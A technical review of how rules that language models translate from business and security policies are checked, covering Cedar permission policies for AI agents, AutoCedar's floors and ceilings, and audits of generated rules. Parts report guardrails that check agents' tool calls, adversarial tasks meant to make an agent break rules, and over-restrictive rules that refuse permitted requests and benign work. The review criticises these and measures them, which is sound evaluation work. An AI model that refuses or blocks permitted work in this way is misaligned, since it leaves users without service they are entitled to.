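With a single translation, the service performs almost the same as three agreeing judges, so its lead over the judges comes mainly from requiring several translations to agree, which makes it approve fewer answers. Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved 3.7 times as many correct answers as the service, and the difference in the share of wrong approvals, 7.3% against 5.6%, could be chance. These figures don't show that a solver working from uncorrected, generated rules is much more trustworthy than a good judge. But a company using the service can see which rule caused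 a wrong verdict and correct it. When people corrected the airline's policy model, both soundness and recall improved.

An and colleagues argue that low recall leads to more deferrals rather than more failures, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. But the 99.4% applies to answers that hadn't been revised to pass the check, and each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. The best evidence on this comes from the 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds, the service approved an answer to one of them, while three agreeing judges approved answers to nine and three other methods approved answers to all 14.

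### What agreement between translators can catch

Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169, a loss of about nine correct approvals for each wrong one prevented. An and colleagues don't report how many of the ten remaining wrong approvals came from shared mistranslations and how many from faulty rules.

Agreement can prevent only the first kind, because the confidence formula compares translations of the answer with each other and does not include the rules M. If the policy model omits the exclusion of staff on probation, for example, the confidence can be 1.0 even though the approval is wrong. Agreement therefore can't reveal any of the three policy translation errors listed in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026): omitting a clause, adding a rule that the text doesn't support, and misstating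 a condition.

Even for translations, agreement is weak evidence if the models are poor. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) had a small fine-tuned model translate each text ten times, then used a solver to group equivalent translations. A translation from the largest group was correct 25.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for one picked at random. Amazon's service is stricter because it requires several models to all agree.

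A system from Fujitsu also makes errors that repetition does not remove. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) turn a company's negotiating guidelines into logic rules and use them to review confidentiality agreements. A language model answers narrow questions about the contract, and a solver applies the rules to the answers. The system was right on 93.4% of 475 decisions that the company's lawyers had verified.

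Malik and colleagues also ran everything ten times. The system gave the same result in all ten runs for 97.0% of the decisions and was right in all ten for 92.1%, so it was wrong every time for 4.9%. The overall error rate was 6.6%, so these repeated errors made up about three quarters of the total, and a vote among the ten runs would not have corrected them. The cause could be a wrong rule or a clause that the model misreads the same way each time.

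Their test of the rules has a related weakness because it includes no compliant passages. They check each rule on one passage that violates it, and a language model repairs the rule if it misses the violation. This can expose a rule that never applies, but a rule that flagged every contract would pass.

Repetition could also help earlier, when a model writes the rules. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, which formalizes medical-device requirements several times and uses disagreements between the versions to find ambiguous wording. The airline's policy is ambiguous in this way, because it offers refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one. Repeated translation might reveal that ambiguity, but it would not reveal an exception on a page the model was never given.

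### Three other systems that turn policies into logic

Other researchers have combined language models and solvers in different ways. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), a model writes a program that calculates outcomes such as baggage fees. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) generates checks that monitor an agent while it works. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules with probabilities to decide whether a chatbot's reply is safe.

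| System | Author of the tested rules | Human check of the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | None described | Accuracy of 0.61 to 1.00 on airline fees and 0.31 on income tax |
| Bhat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, for the main version | Success on telecom tasks rose from 32% to 88% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | People, with help from GPT-5.5 | Yes | Unsafe replies fell from 22.0% to 0.5%; refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0% to 14.4% |

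Nair and colleagues use answer set programming, a form of logic that can handle defaults. One rule can deny refunds to passengers who don't travel unless an exception applies, and another can make denied boarding an exception. The exception overrides the general rule without causing a contradiction. But if the language model leaves out the exception, the program applies the default and returns "no refund" as a definite answer.

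The tax results suggest that faults in generated rules can be common and hard to see. Four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, extracted the facts for 300 questions, and a shared program calculated the tax. All four scored exactly 0.31 overall, with identical scores at each level of difficulty (0.58, 0.28 and 0.07). On airline fees, the same models' scores ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. If misread facts had caused most of the tax errors, the weakest model should have scored lower than the others. The main fault is probably in something that all four share, such as the rules, the schema or the code that converts the output into dollars.

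Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated programs have gaps. Yet the tax program returned exactly one answer to every question, so a user could not have told the right answers from the wrong ones. Models given the full tax policy in a prompt were even less accurate, scoring 0.10 at best.

In Chatterji and colleagues' system, a language model estimates the probability of each condition in a rule, and a solver combines the estimates. When one user asked how to obtain another person's official record, the model estimated a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was. The solver multiplied these to get 0.006, far below the threshold of 0.5, so the system kept the reply.

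Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to the lack of conditions covering whether the record belonged to someone else and whether the user had permission. They add that the reply, which directed the user to the appropriate government office, was arguably safe. Across 200 unsafe prompts, increasing the number of conditions from 4 to 16 cut unsafe replies from four to one, but increasing it to 24 made no further difference. People wrote and checked these rules, so the results don't measure how well a model would translate a policy by itself.

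Bhat and colleagues also tested a version in which a model writes three things for each rule: a formal specification, a program that checks the rule, and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. A person then only has to check the specification against the policy. The success rate on the telecom tasks was 84% with these programs and 88% with Python programs that people had validated.

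Bhat and colleagues found no misread facts in 14,587 tool calls, which a program reads directly, or in 398 values that a small model took from users' messages. Misreading therefore doesn't explain why checks generated from the policy alone raised success only from 32% to 42%. Adding rules based on the agent's past failures raised it to 71%, and adding checks of what each task required raised it to 88%. Part of that gain probably comes from helping the agent finish its tasks rather than making it follow the policy.

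One gap they found was in the policy document itself, which allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A perfect translation of the policy would still have missed the intended rule, and a Lean proof would only have confirmed that the program matched the translation.

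## Agent permissions translated into policy code

An agent with access to a payment system can send money if it misreads a refund rule, whereas a chatbot would only give the customer bad advice. Companies therefore place a program between an agent and its tools to check each proposed action against rules about who may do what. Rules written in a language that a program enforces directly are called *policy-as-code*. *RAISE* trains models to write Cedar, a language Amazon designed for these permission decisions.

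### How Cedar decides a request

A Cedar request has four parts: a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context, which holds details such as the time or an amount. In Cedar, the schema also lists the possible actions, and a policy is a set of `permit` and `forbid` rules, such as this one:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
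when { principal.tier == "Gold" }
unless { context.refundAmount > 1000 };
```

This rule permits refunds of up to $1,000 for gold customers. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies to it and no `forbid` rule does, and it refuses everything else. If sem(P) stands for the set of requests that policy P allows, then

sem(P) = {requests that match a `permit`} − {requests that match a `forbid`}.

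In the airline's refund policy, a general rule and its exception contradicted each other, so the solver could approve neither answer. That can't happen in Cedar, because a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. But an overly broad `forbid` rule cancels permissions without causing a contradiction that someone might notice.

Errors in a rule can also change the outcome. If a rule reads an attribute that a record lacks, Cedar ignores the rule, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Ignoring a `permit` rule can only cause a refusal, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can let through a request it was meant to stop. Cedar's validator guards against this by checking rules against the schema before anyone uses them.

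Cedar's main advantage for generated rules is that a solver can compare two policies on every request the schema can express. To test whether sem(P₁) ⊆ sem(P₂), the solver searches for a request that P₁ allows and P₂ refuses, and it can return any such request as a counterexample. If the inclusion holds in both directions, the two policies are equivalent, even if they are written differently.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example where this helps. A rule offers bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The edit adds a condition, so it looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The comparison shows that the new version is more permissive, but not whether the company wanted that.

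### What Amazon's generic checks prove

AgentCore Policy is Amazon's commercial checkpoint for agents, and it became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It refuses every tool call that no policy permits. Administrators can write the rules in Cedar or in plain English, which a language model translates. A program generates the schema from the tools' own descriptions, so the schema is only as trustworthy as those descriptions. The service then checks the generated rules:

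| Check | What it proves | Example of a fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The schema contains every tool and parameter that the rule mentions | A rule about a tool that doesn't exist |
| Impossible conditions | At least one request can match the rule | The customer's tier must be both gold and platinum |
| Blanket permission | The rule doesn't allow every request for an action | The order must be for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100 |
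| Conflict | No `forbid` rule cancels a `permit` rule entirely | One rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100 and another forbids them below $500 |

The four checks are proofs, so their results hold for every possible request. If a check fails, the model gets the result and tries again. But none of the checks compares the rule with the sentence it came from, so if the handbook limits refunds to $1,000 and the model writes 10,000, the rule passes all four.

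A more subtle fault appears in one of the requirements in *RAISE*. Finance managers can make payments only within business hours. The invoice also needs approval, unless the manager is on the corporate network. A model might write one `permit` rule for approved invoices during business hours and a second for requests from the corporate network. With H for business hours, A for an approved invoice and N for the network, the two versions are:

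intended: H ∧ (A ∨ N)

generated: (H ∧ A) ∨ N

They differ in two of the eight combinations, the ones where a manager is on the network outside business hours. The generated policy allows the payment in both. The generic checks find nothing wrong because each rule is valid and can apply, neither makes the other redundant, and two `permit` rules can't conflict.

Cedar also evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones. As InfoQ (2026) points out, many limits that companies want for agents concern a sequence of actions, such as getting approval before a payment. AgentCore now supports Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions on earlier events in a session. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows rules that its translator produced for a fictional bank.

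One sentence in the bank's handbook prohibits a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000. The generated rule adds up every transfer the agent attempted, including refused ones. If the agent mistypes an amount and tries to send $60,000, the rule blocks the transfer but still counts the $60,000 towards the total. For the next 12 hours, it then blocks every transfer in that session, even one of $10. AWS considers it safer for a cap to count attempts, and recommends that authors specify whether refused transfers count.

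Another sentence forbids transfers unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for that account in the past 15 minutes. The translator turned this into a `permit` rule with verification as its condition, which enforces the requirement only if no other rule permits transfers. If a later sentence lets customers move up to $100 between their own accounts, and the translator makes it a second `permit` rule, those transfers no longer need verification.

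The translator sets aside some rules that Dogwood can't express, such as a ban on wire transfers on bank holidays, and lists them for the company. This is safer than translating them approximately, because someone can then enforce them another way. AWS leaves the document's owner to decide whether the translated rules match the author's meaning.

### Floors and ceilings in AutoCedar

To check a policy against its requirements, a solver needs a formal version of those requirements. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, build one out of small pieces that a reviewer can approve separately. Their running example is a musician who shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download its tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track once it is released, and the app should refuse everything else. The system, AutoCedar, works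 in five steps:

1. A language model proposes the schema, one declaration at a time.
2. The model maps each sentence to the requests it affects. Being in the band and being the producer are two separate ways to qualify for a download, and the embargo restricts both.
3. The model writes each condition in Cedar. The embargo becomes `!resource.underEmbargo`, where `!` means "not".
4. A program combines the approved conditions into a verification plan.
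5. The model writes the policy, and the solver checks it against the plan. If a check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with a counterexample, and tries again. By default it gets 20 attempts.

The reviewer in the first three steps can be a person or another language model.

The plan consists mainly of floors and ceilings. A *floor* is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a *ceiling* limits what it may allow. For one kind of request, such as downloads, let L contain everything in the floors and U everything that the ceilings permit. The policy passes if

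L ⊆ sem(P) ⊆ U,

where sem(P) here includes only requests of that kind. Downloads have one floor for band members and one for the producer, and both exclude tracks under embargo. Because the app should refuse everything else, the ceiling is the two floors combined. L and U are then equal, and the policy must allow exactly that set. If a document doesn't make clear whether its list is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. For an incomplete list, the ceilings contain only the stated restrictions, and the policy may allow other requests within them.

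Vatsa and colleagues tested the check by deleting the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver returned a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

Joining the floors always produces a policy that satisfies a plan AutoCedar has calculated, so a correct plan already contains a correct policy. If the plan is wrong, the policy will be wrong too, however well the model performs the last step. The plan also covers only actions that the requirements mention. If the app's schema has an action for deleting tracks and the model adds a rule that permits it, no floor or ceiling will exclude that rule, even though the musician asked the app to refuse everything else.

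### A role that doesn't specify which band

The album example also contains a vocabulary fault that the plan can't detect. Suppose the schema stores each user's role as text. The condition for band members is then `principal.role == "band member"`, which lets a member of any band on the site download this album. The floor, the ceiling and the policy all use that condition, so they agree. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect this misreading, so the reviewer has to catch it in the schema.

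When they ran the example with Claude Haiku 5.5, the model avoided this mistake. It linked each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members, and wrote the condition as `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)`.

But it made the same mistake with the producer. The condition in that run is `principal.isProducer`, a true-or-false value stored with the user and not linked to any album. If the site hosts other albums, their producers can download this one too. A language model reviewed the run and approved the condition, and the policy passed all seven checks in its plan.

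Vatsa and colleagues use this condition to show how AutoCedar handles corrections. If a reviewer decides that the sentence covers only this album's producer, AutoCedar sends the sentence back to the model, adds a `producer` attribute to albums and keeps the existing approvals of the other conditions. The paper presents the narrower reading as a decision the reviewer might make later, but in a document about a single album, "the producer" can hardly mean every producer on the site.

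### Requests from real requirements documents

AutoCedar's first benchmark, CedarBench, has 221 tasks, each with a schema and a plan. AutoCedar produced a passing policy for every task with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at an average cost of less than five cents. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 in one attempt with only the schema and the requirement, 94 with repeated attempts and plain solver feedback, and 100 when the feedback also specified the direction of the repair. These results show that models can write policies that meet a formal target when they are given one.

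In a harder test, AutoCedar had to write the schema and plan itself from three sets of published requirements: IBM's for course registration, CyberChair's for conference management and iTrust's for health records. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 requests, each with an expected decision, from another team's annotations of these documents. They compared AutoCedar with direct generation, in which the same model, GPT-6-Luna, writes the schema and policy without a plan. They translated each request into the generated schema by hand and counted it as expressible if the translation kept its meaning.

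| Requirements | Requests | Direct: expressible | Direct: correct | AutoCedar: expressible | AutoCedar: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 67 | 47 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| CyberChair | 41 | 17 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| iTrust | 208 | 189 | 51 | 181 | 179 |

Direct generation correctly decided only 51 of the 189 iTrust requests its schema could express, while AutoCedar correctly decided 179 of 181. The directly generated schema could express more requests because it used generic resources and broad actions, but it lost the distinctions the decisions depended on. Direct generation would have ranked first on iTrust if schemas were judged only by how many requests they could express.

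Direct generation did better on the other two sets, where it decided 58 of 64 expressible requests (91%) correctly. The 138 wrong decisions on iTrust came from one schema and one policy, so they are better evidence of how much harm a few bad design choices can do than of how often a model makes them. Vatsa and colleagues don't report how many of these decisions wrongly permitted a request and how many wrongly refused one.

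They also showed 14 people excerpts from both systems' policies and asked which handled a given request better. The participants chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. This compared finished policies and didn't test whether people would catch mistakes while reviewing a plan.

### Plans that were wrong

A further experiment tested both methods on 200 cases, each with a gold-standard policy that a program had compiled from a structured description. A language model then rewrote each description as a requirement in ordinary language. Both methods received the correct schema, which prevented vocabulary faults like the one with the band. A policy counted as correct only if the solver proved that it allowed exactly the same requests as the gold-standard policy.

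Direct generation matched the gold policy in 132 cases (66%) and AutoCedar in 178 (89%). AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies passed their own verification plans. The other 19 finished policies therefore had a proof that they met their plan and were still wrong. In all 19, the plan was at fault:

| Fault in the plan | Cases | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A floor included requests that the gold policy refuses | 16 | Over-permissive |
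| A ceiling excluded requests that the gold policy allows | 2 | Over-restrictive |
| Both | 1 | Both |

So 17 of the 19 policies, or 8.6% of all the policies that passed, allowed something the gold policy forbids. This is the worse kind of error for an access-control system, because a user who gets too much access has little reason to complain.

The way AutoCedar builds floors probably explains the imbalance. A floor joins its conditions with "and", so if the model omits a condition or writes it too loosely, the floor becomes too large and the policy must allow the extra requests. Only an extra or overly strict condition makes a floor too small. If models omit conditions more often than they invent them, most faults will be over-permissive.

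Vatsa and colleagues conclude that passing the plan is a strong indicator of correctness, since 178 of 197 policies (90.4%) were right. They have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers, so a language model evidently reviewed these plans. A careful person might have caught some of the 19 faults. But they also acknowledge that their requirements were more explicit than real documents, which would tend to make the plans more accurate than they would be in a company.

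*RAISE*, which tested models on 375 scenarios, also uses the plans to measure correctness. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, but their policies satisfied the full plan in only 33.6% and 30.7% of scenarios, respectively. A few wrong plans could not account for such a large gap between validity and correctness.

The gap may still look wider than it is because AutoCedar generated the plans, and a plan can settle an ambiguous phrase differently than another careful reader would. A 9-billion-parameter model reached 46.9% after training on policies from the same source. Some of its advantage over much larger models could come from learning how AutoCedar tends to interpret requirements.

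### Rules for a medical-records agent

Most deployed agents have no gold policy, so researchers need another way to judge generated rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports how many runs its rules blocked on MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks for agents that read and update medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, so the paper uses one from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026).

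That policy was itself written largely by language models. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of its 88 rules. The other 38 came from an automated hazard analysis that produced 5,138 candidates, from which Hong and colleagues drew a small sample. No medical expert judged them, and some of the 88 rules were impossible to follow with the available tools. The rules therefore have no intent behind them in the usual sense, so a translation can be faithful only to their text.

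Hong and colleagues found that 57 of the rules were in scope for the agent and that ordinary code could enforce 34 of those. They wrote guardrails for 23 of the 34 by hand. The benchmark already enforced one of the remaining 11, and the other ten required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for different drugs.

In the system that Mondl and colleagues built, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar rules, Cedar's own tools checked them, and another language model judged whether they matched the policy. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the rules. The agents in these runs had used generic web requests, a set of specific tools, or the same tools with the handwritten guardrails. Hong and colleagues had also created 50 adversarial tasks in which a user tries to make the agent break a rule. These are the results for runs that attempted to write to a medical record:

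| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs with a write | Blocked by the generated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Generic requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Benign | Specific tools | 84 | 79 (94%) |
| Benign | Tools with handwritten guardrails | 86 | 85 (99%) |
| Adversarial | Generic requests | 34 | 34 (100%) |
| Adversarial | Specific tools | 33 | 33 (100%) |
| Adversarial | Tools with handwritten guardrails | 32 | 32 (100%) |

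Mondl and colleagues say their rules have higher block rates than the 23 handwritten guardrails because they enforce more of the policy. They don't report how many of the policy's 88 rules their own rules cover. Their appendix contains 39 prohibitions, but only 19 of them cite the policy. The other 20 cite the code of Hong and colleagues' server, which Claude Opus 4.7 translated into Cedar to make the comparison fairer. The 19 correspond to 17 numbered clauses of the policy. One clause can include several of the 88 rules, so this count doesn't prove that the coverage is narrower, but the main evidence that it is wider is the block rate.

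### Why a block rate can't show coverage

Suppose a share v of the runs break the policy. The rules block a share s of those runs and a share f of the runs that comply. The block rate is then

b = vs + (1 − v)f.

Good coverage requires blocking a high share of the runs that break the policy, and over-restriction means blocking a high share of the runs that comply. The experiment measured only the overall share of runs blocked. With the handwritten guardrails in place, the generated rules blocked 85 of 86 benign runs that attempted a write, and a single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked all 86. If 85 of those runs broke the policy, every block could have been correct, but if only 20 did, at least 65 blocks were wrong.

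The generated rules also blocked benign and adversarial runs at nearly the same rate. Among runs with a write, they blocked 253 of the 259 benign ones (98%) and all 99 adversarial ones. An agent can break a rule during a benign task, so the benign rate needn't be zero, but rates this close are no evidence that the rules separate harmful writes from legitimate ones.

The prohibitions that applied most often raise further doubts:

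| Generated rule | Times it applied | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any write | 416 | Policy |
| No write without the user's confirmation | 416 | Policy |
| Stop after a tool error | 346 | Policy |
| The priority of a service request must be "stat" (immediate) | 280 | Server code |

The first two rules test the same condition, so the two counts of 416 are probably the same writes counted twice. Cedar doesn't store the conversation, so a separate program reads it and sets a variable to true if the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it in the latest message. Cedar's proofs don't cover that program. If the program misses a confirmation, the rule blocks a legitimate write.

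Some of the 416 were probably real violations, because Hong and colleagues' agents had the full policy in their prompts and could have asked for confirmation. But a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. In a live run, the agent might have asked the user, got confirmation and finished the task.

The tool-error rule blocks every tool call after an error. The policy asks the agent to stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps, but the rule doesn't check whether the agent has done so. Hong and colleagues suggest that their guardrails helped agents finish tasks because a blocked agent could read the error message and try a safer call. The generated rule would block that second call. If only a successful tool call can clear the error, one error would also end the agent's work for the session.

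The generated rule that forbids every priority except "stat" is not in the policy. The policy forbids urgent priority unless the user has asked for it, and another generated rule enforces that. Together, the two rules force an agent ordering a routine test to leave the priority field blank. Cedar's generic checks don't flag this, because each rule can apply and two `forbid` rules never conflict.

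Some of the generated rules are stricter than the policy. The policy lets an agent backdate an entry if the user explicitly asks for it. Three rules taken from the server code block any entry dated more than an hour from the benchmark's clock, even if the user asked for it, and they applied 147 times. One of the three is labeled in a comment as narrower than the policy. Another rule blocks searches for more than 50 records, a limit Mondl and colleagues chose themselves. The policy requires only that agents retrieve what they need.

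The paper also states that runs without a write can't be blocked, but its totals contradict this. The rules blocked 173 of the 300 benign runs with the specific tools, and only 79 of those 173 had attempted a write. The other 94 were among the 216 benign runs that attempted no write.

### Measuring both kinds of error

To measure coverage and over-restriction separately, someone has to label each action as allowed or forbidden without looking at the generated rules. Researchers can then report the share of forbidden actions that the rules block and the share of allowed actions that they let through. A rule that forbids all writes would block 100% of the forbidden writes but let through 0% of the allowed ones. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode in AgentCore that records what a policy would decide without enforcing it. This mode could supply actions from real traffic, but someone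 would still have to label them.

A second measure is whether the agent still finishes its work in live runs on benign tasks. Mondl and colleagues chose not to measure this, although they warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way. Hong and colleagues measured it for their handwritten guardrails. The success rate was 64% with generic requests, 59% with the specific tools and 67% with the guardrails added to those tools. The increase from 59% to 67% was statistically significant, so the guardrails did not reduce success overall.

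Their other headline result, that the guardrails cut violations from 23% to zero, was guaranteed because they counted only violations of the rules that the guardrails enforce, and the guardrails reject every such action. The success rate is better evidence, but only 86 of the 300 runs with guardrails attempted a write, so the guardrails could interfere with writes without changing the overall rate much. A fair test of the generated rules would measure success separately on tasks that require changing a patient's record.

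## Automated audits of generated schemas and rules

A person can compare a few generated rules with their source, but Amazon's service produced 1,467 rules from one policy document. Developers therefore run automatic checks first. Most of these checks take only the formal rules or the ontology as input, so they cannot detect a well-formed rule that differs from the policy.

### Syntax, consistency and vacuity

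A syntax check takes one rule and the schema. It finds misspelt operators, undeclared variables and values of the wrong type, such as text where the schema requires a number. Suppose a model translates the parental-leave rule with "or" instead of "and":

`(=> (or isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

A rule can have valid syntax and still wrongly grant leave to full-time staff on their first day. A wrong term can also pass a syntax check. In an example from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, DeepSeek-R1 used the predicate "Adores" to translate "a design by Max", and the formula compiled.

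A consistency check looks for contradictions among all the rules or axioms. It accepts the "or" rule because nothing contradicts it. It also accepts the axiom that anyone with a contract is an employee, unless the ontology contains a disjointness axiom and a record that together contradict it. At Siemens, a consistency check revealed only one of the five defects.

A vacuity check looks for rules that can never apply or never change a decision. For if-then rules, one test is enough. Let A ⇒ B be the rule and M′ all the other rules. The rule is vacuous if

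M′ ⊨ (A ⇒ B).

This holds if the other rules make A impossible, because a conditional with an impossible condition is always true. It also holds if the other rules already imply B whenever A is true.

The test can expose a fault that a consistency check misses. In the handbook whose summary page omits the full-time condition, the stricter leave rule follows from the looser one, so the solver reports the stricter rule as vacuous. But the looser rule is the wrong one, so deleting the stricter rule removes the warning and still lets part-time staff take leave.

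Some rules pass the test but never apply in practice. The solver considers every value the schema allows, so the exclusion based on `monthsOfService` passes even if every translation uses `tenureMonths`.

### Pitfall scanners

A pitfall scanner searches an ontology for patterns that often indicate bad design. The best-known scanner, OOPS!, predates the widespread use of language models and checks for a catalogue of mistakes that people make, such as omitting disjointness axioms or creating two classes for one concept. NeOn-GPT uses OOPS! in its repair loop.

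In *Pitfalls in AI-Generated Ontologies*, Lisena, Plu and colleagues at the French research institute EURECOM and the company Lettria argue that OOPS! misses faults typical of language models. An ontology engineer read generated ontologies to collect recurring faults, and the team built a detector for 19 of them. Eight have no counterpart in OOPS!, and one is the reverse of the human mistake of leaving out disjointness, which OOPS! does warn about. A model may also declare a class disjoint from its own parent class, such as `PreeclampsiaRisk` from `MaternalRisk`.

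The detector combines graph queries, a reasoner, measures of word similarity and a language model. Lisena and colleagues ran it on two ontologies that their own system had generated. CSRD comes from large companies' annual reports and has 361 classes. RED comes from 30 short BBC documents and has 601. These are some of the results, as shares of all classes or relations:

| Category | Fault | Example | CSRD | RED |
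|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Class disjoint from its own parent | `DataProvider` and `Company` | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Logical | Contradiction found by a reasoner | None | 0% | 0% |
| Structural | Specific class not linked to the general one | `ResalePolicy` is not under `Policy` | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Structural | Unnecessary disjointness | `MarketMovement` and `StockPriceMovement` | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| Naming | Relation's name repeats the class it points to | `affectsCompany` | 24.1% | 8.1% |
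| Semantic | Class under a conflicting parent | `AssetProtection` is under `Wrongdoing` | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Semantic | Two relations with the same meaning | `hasChild` and `hasChildren` | 5.9% | 5.7% |

The two logical results conflict. A class that is disjoint from its own parent cannot have members, so a reasoner that lists such classes should have reported `DataProvider`. The reasoner step probably tested only whether the whole ontology was consistent.

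Lisena and colleagues conclude that the faults affect only a small part of each ontology, based on mean rates of 0.9% for CSRD and 1.5% for RED. These are harmonic means, which depend mostly on the smallest values. The ordinary averages of the 19 rates are 4.3% and 3.6%. Conflicting parents alone involve about 29 classes in CSRD and 52 in RED, and each of those classes could inherit the wrong rules in a logic layer.

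Some of the flags are false alarms. For example, the detector suggests that "corporate acquisition" and "corporate takeover" may be synonyms. Nobody has yet checked the flags by hand. The evaluation also didn't run OOPS! on the same ontologies, so it can't show how many of these faults the older scanner would have missed.

The detector finds conflicting parents by looking for names with opposite or dissimilar meanings. It would probably accept `AgencyWorker` under `Employee` because the names are similar.

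### Competency questions

A competency question is a question that an ontology must be able to answer, such as "Which staff may take parental leave?" Developers usually turn each question into a database query and run it on the ontology. A failed query shows that a class or relation is missing.

Many of these queries return only yes or no, and they return yes if a matching pattern occurs anywhere. An ontology that lists the wrong staff as eligible for leave therefore passes a query that only tests whether it records who may take leave. To catch the error, someone has to write down an expected answer, for example that agency drivers may not take parental leave. If a model writes both the ontology and the questions, it may leave the same cases out of both.

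Even yes-or-no questions can separate a reasonable draft from a bad one. In *OG-NSD*, Skaperdas, Cami and Bassiliades had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, draft an ontology of cash machines from 30 written requirements. A draft generated with little randomness passed 11 of 21 questions and had an F1 of 0.48 against a reference ontology, while one generated with more randomness passed two questions and had an F1 of 0.11.

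### Round-trip translation

A round-trip check translates a formula back into English and then into logic again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use four steps:

1. A language model translates a rule's text x into a formula y.
2. The model receives only y and describes it in English as x′.
3. The model translates x′ into a new formula y′.
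4. A solver checks whether y and y′ are equivalent.

If they differ, a language model compares all four texts and identifies the first translation that failed. The system then repairs that translation, repeats the later ones and checks again, for up to three rounds.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from Texas wildlife law. They also had a small, separate language model compare x with x′, and counted a rule as *drifting* if that model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory.

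| Law | Model | Formulas agree before repair | Formulas agree after repair | Drift where they agree | Drift where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Rules whose formulas agreed drifted less often in all four tests, so agreement is some evidence of a good translation. But across all the repair methods, about 16% of the agreeing rules still drifted. That figure isn't an error rate, because the small model makes mistakes on legal text and the researchers had no correct formulas to compare with.

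Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses an error that affects both formulas in the same way. If the first translation drops a condition, the last one may drop it too. This is not a rare coincidence, because y′ depends on the original text only through y. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the three translations, then

y = T₁(x) and y′ = T₃(T₂(y)).

If T₂ and T₃ are perfect, y′ is equivalent to y whether y is right or wrong. Suppose the handbook lets full-time staff take leave after a year unless they are on probation, and the first translation drops the probation clause. An accurate description of y then omits probation too, and an accurate translation of that description reproduces y. More accurate models would therefore make the check worse at catching errors in the first translation.

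Clark and Katz (2026) found evidence for this in *FOL-Proof*. They gave small language models correct formulas and copies with one deliberate error. On two benchmarks of simple English, a round-trip check accepted 78% and 84% of the faulty formulas. On a third benchmark, with longer sentences, it rejected 99% of the faulty formulas but also 99% of the correct ones.

The check is better at finding rules that are hard to translate. In the Texas tests, 26 rules never reached agreement under any repair method. They had features that also cause errors in first translations, such as exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depend on another variable, and concepts missing from the schema.

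### Comparison with an independent formalization

Another way to check a rule is to translate its source text into a formula a second time, without using the first formula, and compare the two. This applies redundant translation to the rules instead of to the chatbot's answers. Because both formulas come from the original text, a condition that only one translator drops will show up as a difference.

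*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to check a model's step-by-step reasoning. A language model translates each step and a stricter restatement of it. If the results differ widely, the system classifies the problem as a translation error rather than a reasoning error. But a model that misinterprets the step can make the same mistake in both translations.

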